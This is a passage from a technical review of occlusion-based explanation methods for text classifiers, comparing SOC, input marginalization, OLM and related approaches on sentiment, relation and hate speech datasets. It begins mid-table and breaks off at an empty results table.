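| SST-2, LSTM, phrases | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.540 | 0.496 | 0.565 |
| Yelp, BERT, words | 0.378 | 0.388 | 0.579 | 0.729 | 0.697 |
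| Yelp, LSTM, words | 0.694 | 0.791 | 0.739 | 0.909 | 0.768 |
| TACRED, BERT, words | 0.765 | 0.199 | 0.297 | 0.532 | 0.798 |
| TACRED, LSTM, words | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.665 | 0.766 | 0.735 |

SOC beats both plain occlusion and GradSHAP in all eight rows. Its gain over plain occlusion is largest for BERT on reviews, where it is 0.40 for words and 0.25 for phrases on SST-2, and 0.32 for words on Yelp. For BERT on SST-2 phrases, a straight-line fit to the plain occlusion scores accounts for 17% of the variation in the human ratings, while a fit to the SOC scores accounts for 44%. With the LSTM, the gain on both review datasets is only about 0.07. For BERT on TACRED, plain occlusion already reaches 0.765 and SOC adds 0.03.

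The corpus average beats SOC in four rows, all for single words. The widest gap is for the LSTM on Yelp, where the corpus average reaches 0.909 and SOC 0.768. Scoring the phrase alone also beats SOC there, at 0.791. Yelp's training set has hundreds of thousands of reviews, so most words appear in many real contexts, which may be better than those from the small LSTM sampler. Another possible reason is that the bag-of-words model learned its weights from the same kind of training texts that the corpus average uses.

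The corpus average is therefore a good choice for common words in a large dataset, and it needs no language model. For phrases, which are rarer, SOC does better in both rows of the table.

### How much does sampling contribute?

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of sampled contexts, K, and found that the correlations rose as K increased. Random error in the scores would produce this pattern even if nothing else changed. Let V be the variance of the exact averaged scores across phrases, and let σ² be the variance of one phrase's occlusion scores across contexts, assumed to be the same for every phrase. The correlation with a reference is then approximately

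observed correlation = exact correlation × √(V / (V + σ²/K)).

If V = 1 and σ = 1.2, a single context gives 64% of the exact correlation, five contexts give 88%, and 20 give 97%. Using more than 20 adds little, which supports the usual choice of K = 20.

Plain occlusion resembles the case K = 1, because the original sentence is one of the contexts in which the phrase can occur. For words in SST-2, plain occlusion's correlation is 90% of SOC's for the LSTM but only 36% of SOC's for BERT. This may be because BERT's scores vary more from context to context, relative to the differences between words. Erratic responses to padding tokens could also lower the correlation, and the experiments don't separate these two causes.

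Replacing neighbouring words with padding tokens also removes their influence, and it takes less computation than sampling replacements. Jin and colleagues tested both methods, and sampling gave much higher correlations for the same window size N. Hiding the original neighbours is therefore not enough, at least with these classifiers and this placeholder. The classifier's output seems to be informative only when other words surround the phrase.

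### Why not score the phrase alone?

Direct Feed runs the classifier only once per phrase, and with the LSTM it comes close to SOC on SST-2 phrases (0.559 against 0.565). It does much worse with BERT, scoring 0.199 on TACRED words compared with 0.798 for SOC.

Jin and colleagues suspected that Direct Feed works only when a classifier happens to give sensible predictions on sentence fragments. To test this, they trained another LSTM on the film reviews together with isolated words with the wrong labels, so that "good" by itself was labeled negative. The new LSTM classified full reviews as accurately as the original.

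| Method | Correlation for words | Correlation for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone, original LSTM | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Phrase alone, LSTM with inverted single words | −0.38 | 0.09 |
| SOC, LSTM with inverted single words | above 0.60 | above 0.55 |

Direct Feed's −0.38 is correct in the sense that this LSTM scores "good" as negative when the word stands alone. But the score would badly mislead someone who wants to understand how the LSTM classifies reviews, since reviews are rarely one word long. SOC avoids this problem by measuring the word inside longer texts.

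Plain occlusion also measures the word inside a longer text, so it would probably have passed this test as well. The experiment is strong evidence against scoring fragments, but it doesn't show that averaging over contexts improves on a single real context.

### Do people trust the explanations more?

Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much each would make them trust the classifier, as Singh and colleagues had done. The best explanation received 4 points and the worst 1. For BERT on film reviews, SOC ranked significantly above agglomerative contextual decomposition (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, the Sampling and Contextual Decomposition method ranked first, significantly above contextual decomposition and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶).

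Neither ranking included plain occlusion, so these results cannot show whether averaging over contexts makes an occlusion-based explanation more convincing. Higher trust is also not always desirable, because an explanation that matches people's intuitions could lead them to trust a classifier that has learned a bad rule. On TACRED, participants saw explanations only for correct predictions, so that ranking doesn't show whether the explanations would help them notice a mistake.

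### What do the two correlations reward?

Both reference scores are nearly independent of context. A bag-of-words model gives "interesting" the same weight in every review. The treebank's annotators rated phrases outside their sentences, so the rating of "interesting" is the same even when the review contains "not interesting". Comparing against these references therefore favors a method whose scores also stay constant, even over one that correctly measures the effect of each deletion.

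The invented classifier shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose that "interesting" and "dull" occur equally often and have bag-of-words weights of +1 and −1. Removing "interesting" lowers the classifier's score by 2 points, or raises it by 2 after a negator, and removing "dull" has the opposite effects. If a negator precedes each word in one review out of ten, plain occlusion correctly measures the effect of every deletion, but its scores have a correlation of only 0.8 with the weights. The averaged scores are +1.6 for "interesting" and −1.6 for "dull" in every review, so their correlation with the weights is 1. The correlation for plain occlusion in this example is 1 − 2q, where q is the share of contexts with a negator (for q below 0.5).

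The references also come from outside the classifier. If the classifier adds two points for "Tuesday" and the bag-of-words model doesn't, a correct explanation of the classifier will lower the correlation. If the classifier wrongly treats an idiom as negative, an accurate score for that idiom will differ from the human rating. The measures therefore test plausibility (whether an explanation matches human judgment or a simpler model) more than faithfulness (whether it reflects what the classifier computes).

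Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, provide evidence that these measures reward isolating a phrase from its context. Their method, ArchAttribute, replaces every word outside the phrase with the token "_" and subtracts the score of a text made only of "_" tokens:

ArchAttribute score = s(phrase among blanks) − s(all blanks).

This is the effect of the phrase alone, so the method needs no sampling and runs the classifier only twice per phrase. Tsang and colleagues tested it on a BERT classifier for film reviews. They used the same two measures but included only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores.

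| Method | Correlation for words | Correlation for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain occlusion | 0.427 | 0.639 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| SOC | 0.768 | 0.794 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 |

SOC again beats plain occlusion by a wide margin in a separately run experiment, which supports the 2020 result. But ArchAttribute does best even though it leaves out every interaction with the context, so this is a poor test of whether scores capture a word's usual effect in real sentences.

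The ArchAttribute result also seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that padding the context works much worse than sampling it. The placeholder may explain the difference, because "_" is an ordinary token that could have appeared in BERT's training text, while a classifier normally ignores padding tokens. The selection of scores also matters, because extreme scores are further apart and so tend to have higher correlations, and each method had a different set of extremes. However, Tsang and colleagues report similar results for larger shares of the scores, so the selection probably doesn't explain ArchAttribute's lead over SOC.

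They also object that SOC's scores don't satisfy completeness, which requires the scores of separate, non-interacting groups of words to add up to the text's score minus the score of a blank text. If "charming" is the only word in a review that affects the invented classifier, the review scores 2, but "charming" gets only 1.28 when 40% of its sampled contexts contain "funny". This is a drawback for dividing up one review's score, but it matters less for estimating how "charming" usually affects the classifier, because the missing 0.72 reflects how often other reviews make the word partly redundant.

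The correlations are biased, but they are still evidence about the classifier. Neither plain occlusion nor SOC uses the human ratings, and SOC's sampler learns from text without sentiment labels, so any agreement with the ratings must come mainly from the classifier's responses. SOC's correlation of 0.663 suggests that BERT has learned to distinguish positive from negative phrases roughly as people do, and that plain occlusion scores partly obscure this.

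A better test would check how well a score predicts the classifier's behaviour on new text. Researchers could compute the score of "interesting" in one review, remove the word from a different review, and compare the resulting change in the classifier's output with the score. For the invented word with a negator in 10% of contexts, plain occlusion has a mean squared error of 2.88 on this test, and the exact average has 1.44. The exact average always halves the error if the two reviews are independent draws from the same distribution, because it removes the variation due to the first context and leaves only that due to the second.

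An imperfect sampler would still do well in this example. If it produced twice as many negators as real reviews contain, an average of 20 contexts would have an error of about 1.7. On the original review, plain occlusion has an error of zero by definition, while the exact average has an expected error of 1.44. The test would therefore measure separately how well each method describes general behaviour and how well it explains a single prediction. Jin and colleagues' experiments don't include this test.

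### Later comparisons

Few later studies include SOC among the methods they compare. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (2022), Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues applied SOC to BERT classifiers that detect misogyny in English and Italian tweets, and compared it with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. To test faithfulness, they removed one token at a time and checked whether removing the high-scoring tokens changed the predicted probability most.

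One of their test sentences was "You are a smart woman", which the English classifier wrongly labelled as misogynous. Removing "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 48 percentage points. SHAP and SOC both attributed the label mainly to "woman", with scores of 0.78 and 0.52, scaled so that the absolute values in a sentence add up to 1. Integrated Gradients gave the word −0.20, which has the wrong sign. Attanasio and colleagues conclude that SHAP and SOC are both plausible and faithful, and recommend them for explaining misogyny classifiers.

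Other examples in the same study are less favourable to SOC. The classifier also mislabelled "Ann is in the kitchen", and removing "kitchen" lowered the probability by 24 points. SOC gave "kitchen" 0.07, less than the 0.10 it gave "the", although removing "the" lowered the probability by only 13 points. In an abusive tweet, SOC gave two vulgar words nearly equal scores, 0.29 and 0.26, although removing the first lowered the probability by 13 points and removing the second changed it by less than one point.

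The result for the abusive tweet is expected when scores are averaged over contexts. The second word may push many tweets towards the misogynous label, even though this tweet contains enough other evidence without it. By the deletion test, the word's averaged score is unfaithful, but the test is itself plain occlusion, measured in probabilities, so plain occlusion would pass it perfectly. Attanasio and colleagues didn't compare SOC with plain occlusion. They discuss individual examples without reporting overall scores, and judge plausibility by their own expectations. Their study supports SOC over gradient methods for these classifiers, but it gives no reason to prefer SOC to plain occlusion.

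*Extend and Explain* (Stremmel, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reports a more systematic comparison on hospital discharge summaries. They used Big Bird, a Transformer for long documents, to predict diagnoses, and compared SOC with random selection and with their own method, the Masked Sampling Procedure. That method splits a document into ten-token blocks and masks each block with 10% probability. It runs the classifier on many such versions and measures how much the predicted probability drops, on average, when a given block is hidden.

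Two clinicians independently judged 400 blocks from each method without knowing which method had selected them. They marked a block as informative if it would help make the diagnosis. The table shows how many blocks each clinician marked as informative.

| Method | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 7 | 10 |
| SOC | 41 | 45 |
| Masked Sampling Procedure | 72 | 75 |

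SOC found over four times as many informative blocks as random selection, but the Masked Sampling Procedure found about 1.7 times as many as SOC. The clinicians agreed on 96% of the blocks, so individual judgement doesn't explain the gap. But their answers, like the phrase ratings, measure plausibility. If the classifier relied on a pattern with no medical meaning, a block that correctly revealed that pattern would count as uninformative.

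Redundancy is a likely reason for SOC's weaker result. The median summary has 1,430 tokens, and SOC replaced only the ten on either side of each block. If a summary mentions pneumonia in several places, removing one mention hardly changes the prediction, whichever words surround it. The Masked Sampling Procedure sometimes hides several mentions together, so it can detect their influence. Jin and colleagues had anticipated this problem and suggested replacing occlusion with Shapley values within each sampled context when a long text has other evidence outside the window.

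Stremmel and colleagues instead object that a good language model will sample words similar to the originals, so the original context partly survives. This objection is plausible for clinical notes, where the rest of the document can make a missing phrase easy to guess. It applies less to short reviews, where a wide window leaves few clues about the original words.

SOC was also slow on these documents. With 100 sampled contexts per block, it averaged 17.8 hours per summary, compared with 0.9 hours for the Masked Sampling Procedure. The gap widens with document length because SOC processes every block separately, while the Masked Sampling Procedure tests many blocks in each run. Stremmel and colleagues didn't test plain occlusion, which would have been far faster than SOC.

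Comparisons from 2023 onwards that include SOC are hard to find. Ju and colleagues cite it but leave it out of their 2023 comparison of hierarchical and non-hierarchical explanations. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) evaluates six methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, but not SOC. *B-cos LM* (2025) proposes a way to make language models easier to explain and compares its explanations with those from a similar range of methods, but not with SOC's. SOC's running time and its need for a suitable sampler may have discouraged researchers from including it.

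## Should the phrase itself also be replaced by sampled words?

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) samples new words around a phrase but replaces the phrase itself with padding tokens. A language model could replace the phrase with sampled words too. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) and Harbecke and Alt's OLM (occlusion and language modeling, 2020) do this while keeping the rest of the sentence unchanged.

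Averaging over sampled contexts measures how a phrase usually changes the classifier's score. If the phrase is replaced by sampled words instead, the average measures its effect in one particular sentence, compared with other words likely to appear there.

The invented classifier scores "The film is not interesting" at −2.5. Suppose a language model replaces "interesting" with a positive adjective 60% of the time, a negative one 20% of the time and a neutral one 20% of the time. Positive adjectives affect the score as "interesting" does, negative ones have the opposite effect, and neutral ones count as blanks. The refilled sentence then scores −0.5 − 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = −1.3 on average, so "interesting" gets −2.5 − (−1.3) = −1.2.

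The table gives the word's score under all four combinations, with a negator in 10% of the sampled contexts and the same mix of adjectives in every context.

| | Placeholder replaces the phrase | Sampled words replace the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | Plain occlusion: −2 | Input marginalization, OLM: −1.2 |
| Sampled contexts | SOC: +1.6 | Both sampled: +0.96 |

Sampling the context reverses the sign because most contexts contain no negator. Sampling the phrase only shrinks the score, because most of the likely replacements are positive too.

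If p′ is a sampled replacement for the phrase p, the replacement score is s(x) − E[s(x with p′)]. Subtracting and adding the score of the text with a placeholder gives

replacement score = [s(x) − s(x∖p)] − E[s(x with p′) − s(x∖p)].

The first bracket is the phrase's plain occlusion score, and the second term is the average occlusion score of its likely replacements. The placeholder's score s(x∖p) appears in both and cancels, which is the method's main advantage.

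### Why a placeholder can mislead

Kim and colleagues object that a text with a placeholder is an out-of-distribution input. Neural networks tend to be less confident about such inputs, so replacing almost any word with a placeholder can lower the predicted probability, even if the word carries no information. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers this to 89.0%, so the comma appears to contribute 8.9 percentage points.

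Harbecke and Alt describe a different way this can go wrong, in which a classifier treats ungrammatical text as negative. Removing almost any word from a positive review would then change the prediction, so almost every word would look important, whereas no word in a negative review would look important because removing it would change nothing. The scores would mostly measure the effect of broken grammar rather than the sentiment of the words.

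SOC has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues point out that it averages over context words but still replaces the phrase with zeros. One text in every pair contains padding tokens, so sampling more contexts doesn't help. If the padding lowered the invented classifier's output by half a point in every context, "interesting" would score 2.1 instead of 1.6. The ranking of phrases would stay the same if all their scores shifted equally, but longer phrases need more padding tokens, so their scores may shift more.

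### Input marginalization and OLM

Both methods try the words that could fill the gap and average the classifier's predictions, giving likely words more weight. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had treated unknown input values in a similar way in 2008. In the newer methods, a masked language model (BERT) supplies the weights, so they depend on the rest of the sentence:

P(c | rest) = Σ_w P(w | rest) × P(c | rest with w).

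Here c is the class, "rest" is the sentence without the word, and w runs over the possible replacements, including the original word. OLM subtracts this average from the probability for the original sentence:

OLM score = P(c | x) − P(c | rest).

Input marginalization compares the same two probabilities on a logarithmic scale:

input marginalization score = log₂ odds(P(c | x)) − log₂ odds(P(c | rest)),

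where odds(P) = P/(1 − P). In the comma example, BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" a probability of 0.002. The classifier's probability is 97.7% with "a" and 45.7% with "not". Weighted by their likelihoods, the two alternatives lower the average by only 0.1 percentage points.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so trying them all would take 30,522 classifier runs for each word. Kim and colleagues keep only candidates with a probability above 1 in 100,000. That leaves 791 on average, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. Harbecke and Alt instead draw 100 replacements at random.

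Kim and colleagues compared their method, input marginalization, with "zero erasure", which replaces a word with [PAD], on film reviews. Words that annotators had rated neutral got an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with zero erasure. For reviews correctly classified as positive, 72% of the words rated positive were among the ten highest-scoring words with input marginalization, compared with 64% with zero erasure.

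They also replaced up to 20% of the words in a sentence with words from BERT, one at a time from the highest-scoring down, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A smaller area means the probability fell faster, so the method had ranked influential words higher. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for [UNK] replacement and 0.528 for zero erasure.

The scores depend on the language model as well as the classifier. In one set of examples, "film" scored 0.256 with the original BERT but only 0.007 after Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, and "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. A language model trained on many reviews assigns a high probability to "film" and presumably generates more neutral alternatives to it.

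### A comparison with likely alternatives

A replacement score can have the opposite sign to the word's ordinary meaning. Harbecke applied OLM to "good film, but very glum", which a classifier gave a 98% probability of being positive. "Glum" got a score in favour of the positive class because its sampled replacements were often more negative. Of 100 replacements, 26 were "bad", which lowered the probability to 0.3%. Those 26 draws alone add 0.26 × (0.98 − 0.003) ≈ 0.25 to the score.

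Similarly, OLM gave "forced" a high score in the negative fragment "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", while deletion did not. With "warm" in place of "forced", the classifier's probability of a negative review fell to 0.07%. The fragment still sounds negative without "forced", but "warm" adds evidence for a positive review. The high score therefore measures both what "forced" contributed and what its alternatives would contribute.

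OLM and deletion scores can disagree considerably. Harbecke and Alt calculated the correlation between them within each sentence and averaged the results. The average correlation was 0.60 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

A language model tends to write grammatical text, so in the grammar task its replacements repair bad sentences and rarely damage good ones. For "John paid me against the book", it suggested "for" in place of "against", which made the sentence acceptable. Among sentences that the classifier judged correctly and with high confidence, Harbecke found an average word score of 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones. A low score in a grammatical sentence therefore doesn't mean that the word is unimportant for the sentence's grammar.

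### Does replacement beat deletion?

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared input marginalization with deleting a word and closing the gap, which the original experiment had not done. They found that the test used by Kim and colleagues favours input marginalization, because both the method and the test use BERT to replace words. When the test deletes words instead, simple deletion performs better than input marginalization.

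The table shows the areas under the probability curve, where lower is better. E-SNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Simple deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, test replaces words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| E-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| E-SNLI, test replaces words | 0.282 | 0.333 |

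Pham and colleagues warn that the same bias affects other common measures, including sufficiency, which keeps only the highest-scoring words, and comprehensiveness, which removes them.

They therefore used tests that don't have this bias. One of them, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-scoring words from the training and test texts, trains new classifiers on what is left, and measures their accuracy. Lower accuracy suggests that the explanation identified more of the useful words. After 10% of the words in film reviews were removed, accuracy was 74.6% with simple deletion scores and 76.2% with input marginalization, compared with 89.2% when random words were removed. The difference between the two scoring methods was statistically significant (p = 0.037). In the other five comparisons, which removed more words or replaced them using BERT, the differences weren't significant.

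Simple deletion also agreed better overall with words that people had marked as important. Its F1 score was 0.534 against 0.519 on film reviews, and 0.232 against 0.093 on reading-comprehension texts of about 300 tokens. These comparisons test plausibility, so they don't show which method better describes the classifier.

In the last test, Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's final layer random weights and measured how much the word scores changed. On film reviews, 71% of the scores changed sign with deletion and 62% with input marginalization. The size of the scores also changed about 1.5 times as much with deletion as with input marginalization. Pham and colleagues take this as evidence that input marginalization is less sensitive to the classifier. The sign changes are weak evidence, because even scores unrelated to the old ones would change sign only about half the time if positive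 and negative scores were equally common.

The tests give no evidence that input marginalization improves on simple deletion. However, Pham and colleagues used only BERT's ten most likely words. On film reviews, the scores from this shortcut had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original version's scores, although the two versions did about equally well on the deletion tests.

### Why predictable words score near zero

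Pham and colleagues trace part of the problem to words that BERT can easily predict. When "stepping" is hidden in a film review's phrase "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives it a probability of 0.9793, compared with 0.0050 for "rolling" and 0.0021 for "casting". Almost all of the average therefore comes from the original sentence, so the method mostly subtracts the model's output for that sentence from itself.

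Let π be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, and let A be the classifier's average probability over all the other words. Then

OLM score = P(c | x) − [π × P(c | x) + (1 − π) × A] = (1 − π) × [P(c | x) − A].

The last bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the score's magnitude can't exceed 1 − π. For "stepping", the limit is 1 − 0.9793 = 0.0207. Even if replacing it with any other word moved the classifier from certainly positive to certainly negative, "stepping" would score about 0.02.

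BERT often predicts the hidden word correctly. The word was its top prediction for 49% of the tokens in film reviews, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in the reading-comprehension texts. In those cases, BERT's average probability for the word was between 0.81 and 0.86, and a probability of 0.81 limits the score to 0.19.

Pham and colleagues apply the limit of 0.19 to input marginalization, but it holds only for differences in probability, as in OLM. On the log-odds scale, the score also depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose that every alternative to "stepping" reduced the probability of a positive review to zero. If that probability was 90% to begin with, the log-odds score would be 0.28. If it was 99.9%, the score would be 4.5. Predictability therefore shrinks input marginalization scores considerably unless the classifier is extremely confident.

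The effect also casts doubt on the earlier result for neutral words. Many of them, such as "the" and "of", are easy to predict from the surrounding text. Their average of 0.053 may partly reflect how well BERT predicts them, rather than how little they affect the classifier.

Harbecke anticipated this objection and defends the low scores, arguing that a word adds little information if the context already makes it nearly certain. That is reasonable for measuring what a reader would learn from the word, but it is a poor answer for a developer who wants to know which words the classifier uses. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. If the classifier had learned to react to "hot" and ignore "air balloons", deleting "hot" would reveal the mistake, but its OLM score couldn't exceed 0.0003.

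One possible repair is to leave the original word out of the average, which is the same as dividing the OLM score by 1 − π. Pham and colleagues consider this but point out that the remaining words are implausible. "Rolling" would receive about a quarter of the weight among replacements for "stepping", and "a good rolling stone for director Sprecher" is another out-of-distribution input. Replacing the whole phrase "stepping stone" may work better, because neither word would remain to make the other predictable.

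### When many words are missing

The same study found a benefit from using BERT in LIME, which usually deletes about half the words in each altered copy of a text. Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's most likely words and repeated the ROAR test, in which lower accuracy is better, on film reviews. After removing the top 10% of words, the retrained classifiers' accuracy was 74.0% with the BERT version and 75.5% with ordinary LIME. At 30%, it was 70.8% and 77.5%. The BERT version also did better when the test replaced words instead of deleting them, but it agreed slightly less with human highlights, with an F1 of 0.557 against 0.568.

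The gain at 30% should be interpreted with some caution because, with ordinary LIME, accuracy was higher after removing 30% of the words than after removing 10%. The pattern of deletions may have given the retrained classifiers clues about the label, in which case accuracy depends on more than how many useful words were lost.

Pham and colleagues attribute the difference between the results for LIME and for single words to the amount of missing text. Deleting one word lowered the classifier's accuracy on film reviews by 3.5 percentage points, while LIME's deletions lowered it by 16.4. They conclude that a single missing word does little harm.

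But accuracy is only a rough guide to this, because it changes only when the predicted label changes. Padding the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" left the prediction positive but gave the comma a misleading score. SOC usually leaves a short gap in an otherwise complete text, so it is more like single-word deletion than like LIME. The case for sampling replacements is stronger for the long phrases near the top of a hierarchy.

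### Does predictability also weaken context sampling?

None of these studies tested whether predictable words are a problem for SOC, but its formula suggests that they are. A good sampler will often put "stone" back after "stepping", just as it would usually restore "hocus" before "pocus". In the review about Sprecher, BERT gives "stone" a probability of 0.976 when only that word is hidden. At that rate, there would be a 62% chance that all 20 sampled contexts contained "stone" (0.976²⁰ ≈ 0.62), which would leave the most important part of the context unchanged.

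The true rate is probably lower, because SOC hides several words on each side. With "a good" and "for director Sprecher" hidden, "out" or "into" could also follow "stepping".

If "stone" returns in every sampled context, SOC still removes "stepping" and measures how much the classifier's score changes. The result is close to the plain occlusion score, so it depends on "stone" but can still be large. OLM replaces the measured word itself with sampled words. If that word is predictable, sampling restores it and its score falls to zero, even if the classifier uses it.

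### Sampling both the phrase and its context

Jin and colleagues recognised that replacing a long phrase with padding could produce out-of-distribution text. They suggested a second round of sampling, in which the language model replaces the phrase after the context has changed. They found no experimental evidence that this improved the explanations, but gave no figures for the comparison.

Their evaluation may have been unable to detect an improvement. By the formula at the start of this section, sampling the phrase subtracts the average occlusion score of its likely replacements. If that average is similar for most phrases, the subtraction shifts all the scores by about the same amount, which doesn't affect their correlation with human ratings or with linear weights.

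The second round of sampling also adds random error. If the algorithm draws one replacement for "interesting" in each of 20 contexts, with the mix of adjectives assumed above, the standard error of the score rises from 0.27 to 0.39, while the score falls from 1.6 to 0.96. Drawing several replacements per context would reduce the error but require more classifier runs. Harbecke also expects the language model's errors to accumulate for longer phrases, where it must fill several positions.

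Sampling both the phrase and its context would make the scores of predictable expressions worse. If the sampler restores "stone" after "stepping", and then restores "stepping" before "stone", the two texts are identical and the difference between the model's outputs is zero. The score would still depend partly on context, as in SOC, and would also understate the importance of predictable words, as in OLM.

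For a whole sentence, however, the second round is easy to interpret. No context remains, so the replacements would be entire sampled reviews, and the score would be the sentence's difference from an average review instead of from a row of padding tokens.

### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

The remaining option is to change the classifier so that placeholders are no longer unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) propose this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, and explain more precisely what is wrong with out-of-distribution inputs. They argue that for one trained classifier, replacing the word is undoubtedly what changed the prediction. This is their reply to the common complaint that a fall in confidence could come from either the missing information or the strangeness of the text.

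Hase and colleagues object that the resulting scores are "socially misaligned", meaning that they don't convey what people expect them to. People expect an importance score to reflect what a classifier learned from its data. But if the training data never contained [MASK], the classifier's response to it depends largely on the network's design and random initial weights. They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone [MASK], so every word's score depends on the classifier's output for an input it never saw in training. Another random seed could therefore change all the scores.

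Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds an incomplete copy of every text to each training batch. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the full text. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also removed most of the differences between ways of hiding words on incomplete texts.

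For classifiers without this training, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from film reviews and sentence pairs. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the tokens with [MASK] or used an attention mask, which stops the network from using a token. Filling the gaps with a language model and averaging the predictions regularly gave accuracy more than ten points below that of the best option.

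They use accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the altered texts are, but this is hard to justify when the replacements are sampled words. If "great" replaces "dull", the new review can be ordinary and still lead the classifier to the wrong label. Low accuracy may therefore come from misleading new evidence rather than from unnatural text.

The good result for [MASK] conflicts with the view of Kim and colleagues, who left it out of their tests because a finished classifier has never seen it in training. The result suggests a low-compute variation on SOC for BERT classifiers, which is to hide the phrase with [MASK] or an attention mask instead of [PAD]. This might reduce the problem without a second round of sampling, but it would not remove it.

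Counterfactual training also changed how important the removed words appeared. On yes-or-no reading questions, Hase and colleagues used random search to find sets of words whose removal most lowered a classifier's confidence. Removing the best sets lowered confidence by 56 percentage points for ordinary classifiers, but by only 32 for those trained on incomplete texts. Part of the 56-point drop probably came from the ordinary classifiers' unreliable responses to missing words.

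Only someone who can train the classifier can use this remedy. Anyone who retrains a finished model to explain it gets an explanation of the new model, which may use words differently. The training may also bring back a form of the predictability problem. A classifier that has to label a review from a tenth of its words learns to infer what the missing words probably expressed. When "stepping" is missing, it may get the same information from "stone", and the occlusion score of "stepping" would again be small. Here, though, the small score would be accurate, because the retrained classifier can do without the word.

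## What happens when a classifier is trained on these scores?

If a classifier reacts to a word it should ignore, a developer can add the word's averaged score to the quantity that training minimises. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this with SOC scores to reduce false alarms in hate speech detection.

### Why group words cause false alarms

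Hate speech is rare, so researchers often collect training posts by searching for keywords or sampling from sites where it is common. Classifiers trained on such collections tend to treat words like "Muslim", "gay" and "black" as evidence of hate in any context. For example, a BERT classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans that used the phrase "black against black".

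Ignoring these words entirely would also cause errors, because "vermin" means something different in a post about Muslims than in a post about rats. Suppose that "Muslims" raises a classifier's hate score by 2, and by a further 3 when the post also contains a dehumanising word such as "vermin". Plain occlusion then gives "Muslims" a score of 5 in a hateful post that contains such a word and 2 in a harmless post that doesn't. If 10% of the sampled contexts contain a dehumanising word, the averaged score is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3.

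The classifier should lose the unwanted effect of 2 and keep the effect of 3. A plain occlusion score from a hateful post is a poor test of this, because "Muslims" would still score 3 there after the unwanted effect was gone. The averaged score, which depends little on context, is a better diagnostic because it would fall from 2.3 to 0.3.

Kennedy and colleagues computed average SOC scores for the words in a test set from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The 20 highest-scoring words for ordinary BERT included "Jews", "Islam" and "Muslim". They also included "Nihon", "Niro" and "nitrous", which few developers would have thought to test. These three presumably scored high because BERT splits unusual words into pieces and they begin with the same letters as a racial slur.

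### The training loss

Kennedy and colleagues chose 25 group words from those with the largest weights in a linear hate speech classifier. They then fine-tuned BERT with the loss

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²,

where L′ is the usual classification loss and the sum runs over the group words in a post. φ(w) is the word's SOC score, computed from the "hate" logit minus the "non-hate" logit. The weight α sets how strongly training pushes these scores towards zero. The sampled contexts come from a separate language model, so training can treat them as fixed texts and adjust only the classifier.

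This loss should leave the classifier fairly free to use group words in combination with other words. Suppose training has removed the 2 and kept the 3. "Muslims" then has a plain occlusion score of 3 in 10% of posts and 0 in the rest, so its average squared score is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. Its exact SOC score is 0.3 in every post, so its average squared SOC score is only 0.3² = 0.09.

With a limited number of samples, random error adds to the penalty. The expected squared score is the squared mean plus the variance divided by the number of samples K:

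E[φ²] = 0.3² + 0.81/K.

Kennedy and colleagues used K = 5 for training, which gives 0.25. K = 1 gives 0.9, the same as plain occlusion. More samples therefore make the scores more precise and also reduce the pressure on useful combinations. The training window was also small (N = 5), so a dehumanising word outside it would stay in every sampled context.

The loss doesn't distinguish useful combinations from harmful ones. If the classifier had learned to react to "Muslims" beside "immigration", SOC would preserve that interaction just as it would the one with "vermin".

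### Results on Gab and news articles

Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the 24,353 posts in the Gab training set as hateful. Kennedy and colleagues tested the classifiers on 1,586 other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the group words. They assumed that none of the articles was hateful, so they counted every article flagged as hate as a false alarm. A classifier that never predicts hate would get 100% on the articles, so the F1 score on Gab matters too.

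They compared the SOC penalty with a penalty on plain occlusion scores and with word removal, which deletes the group words from both training and test texts. The table gives means over ten training runs, with standard deviations for the last two columns.

| Method | Precision, Gab | Recall, Gab | F1, Gab | Accuracy, news articles |
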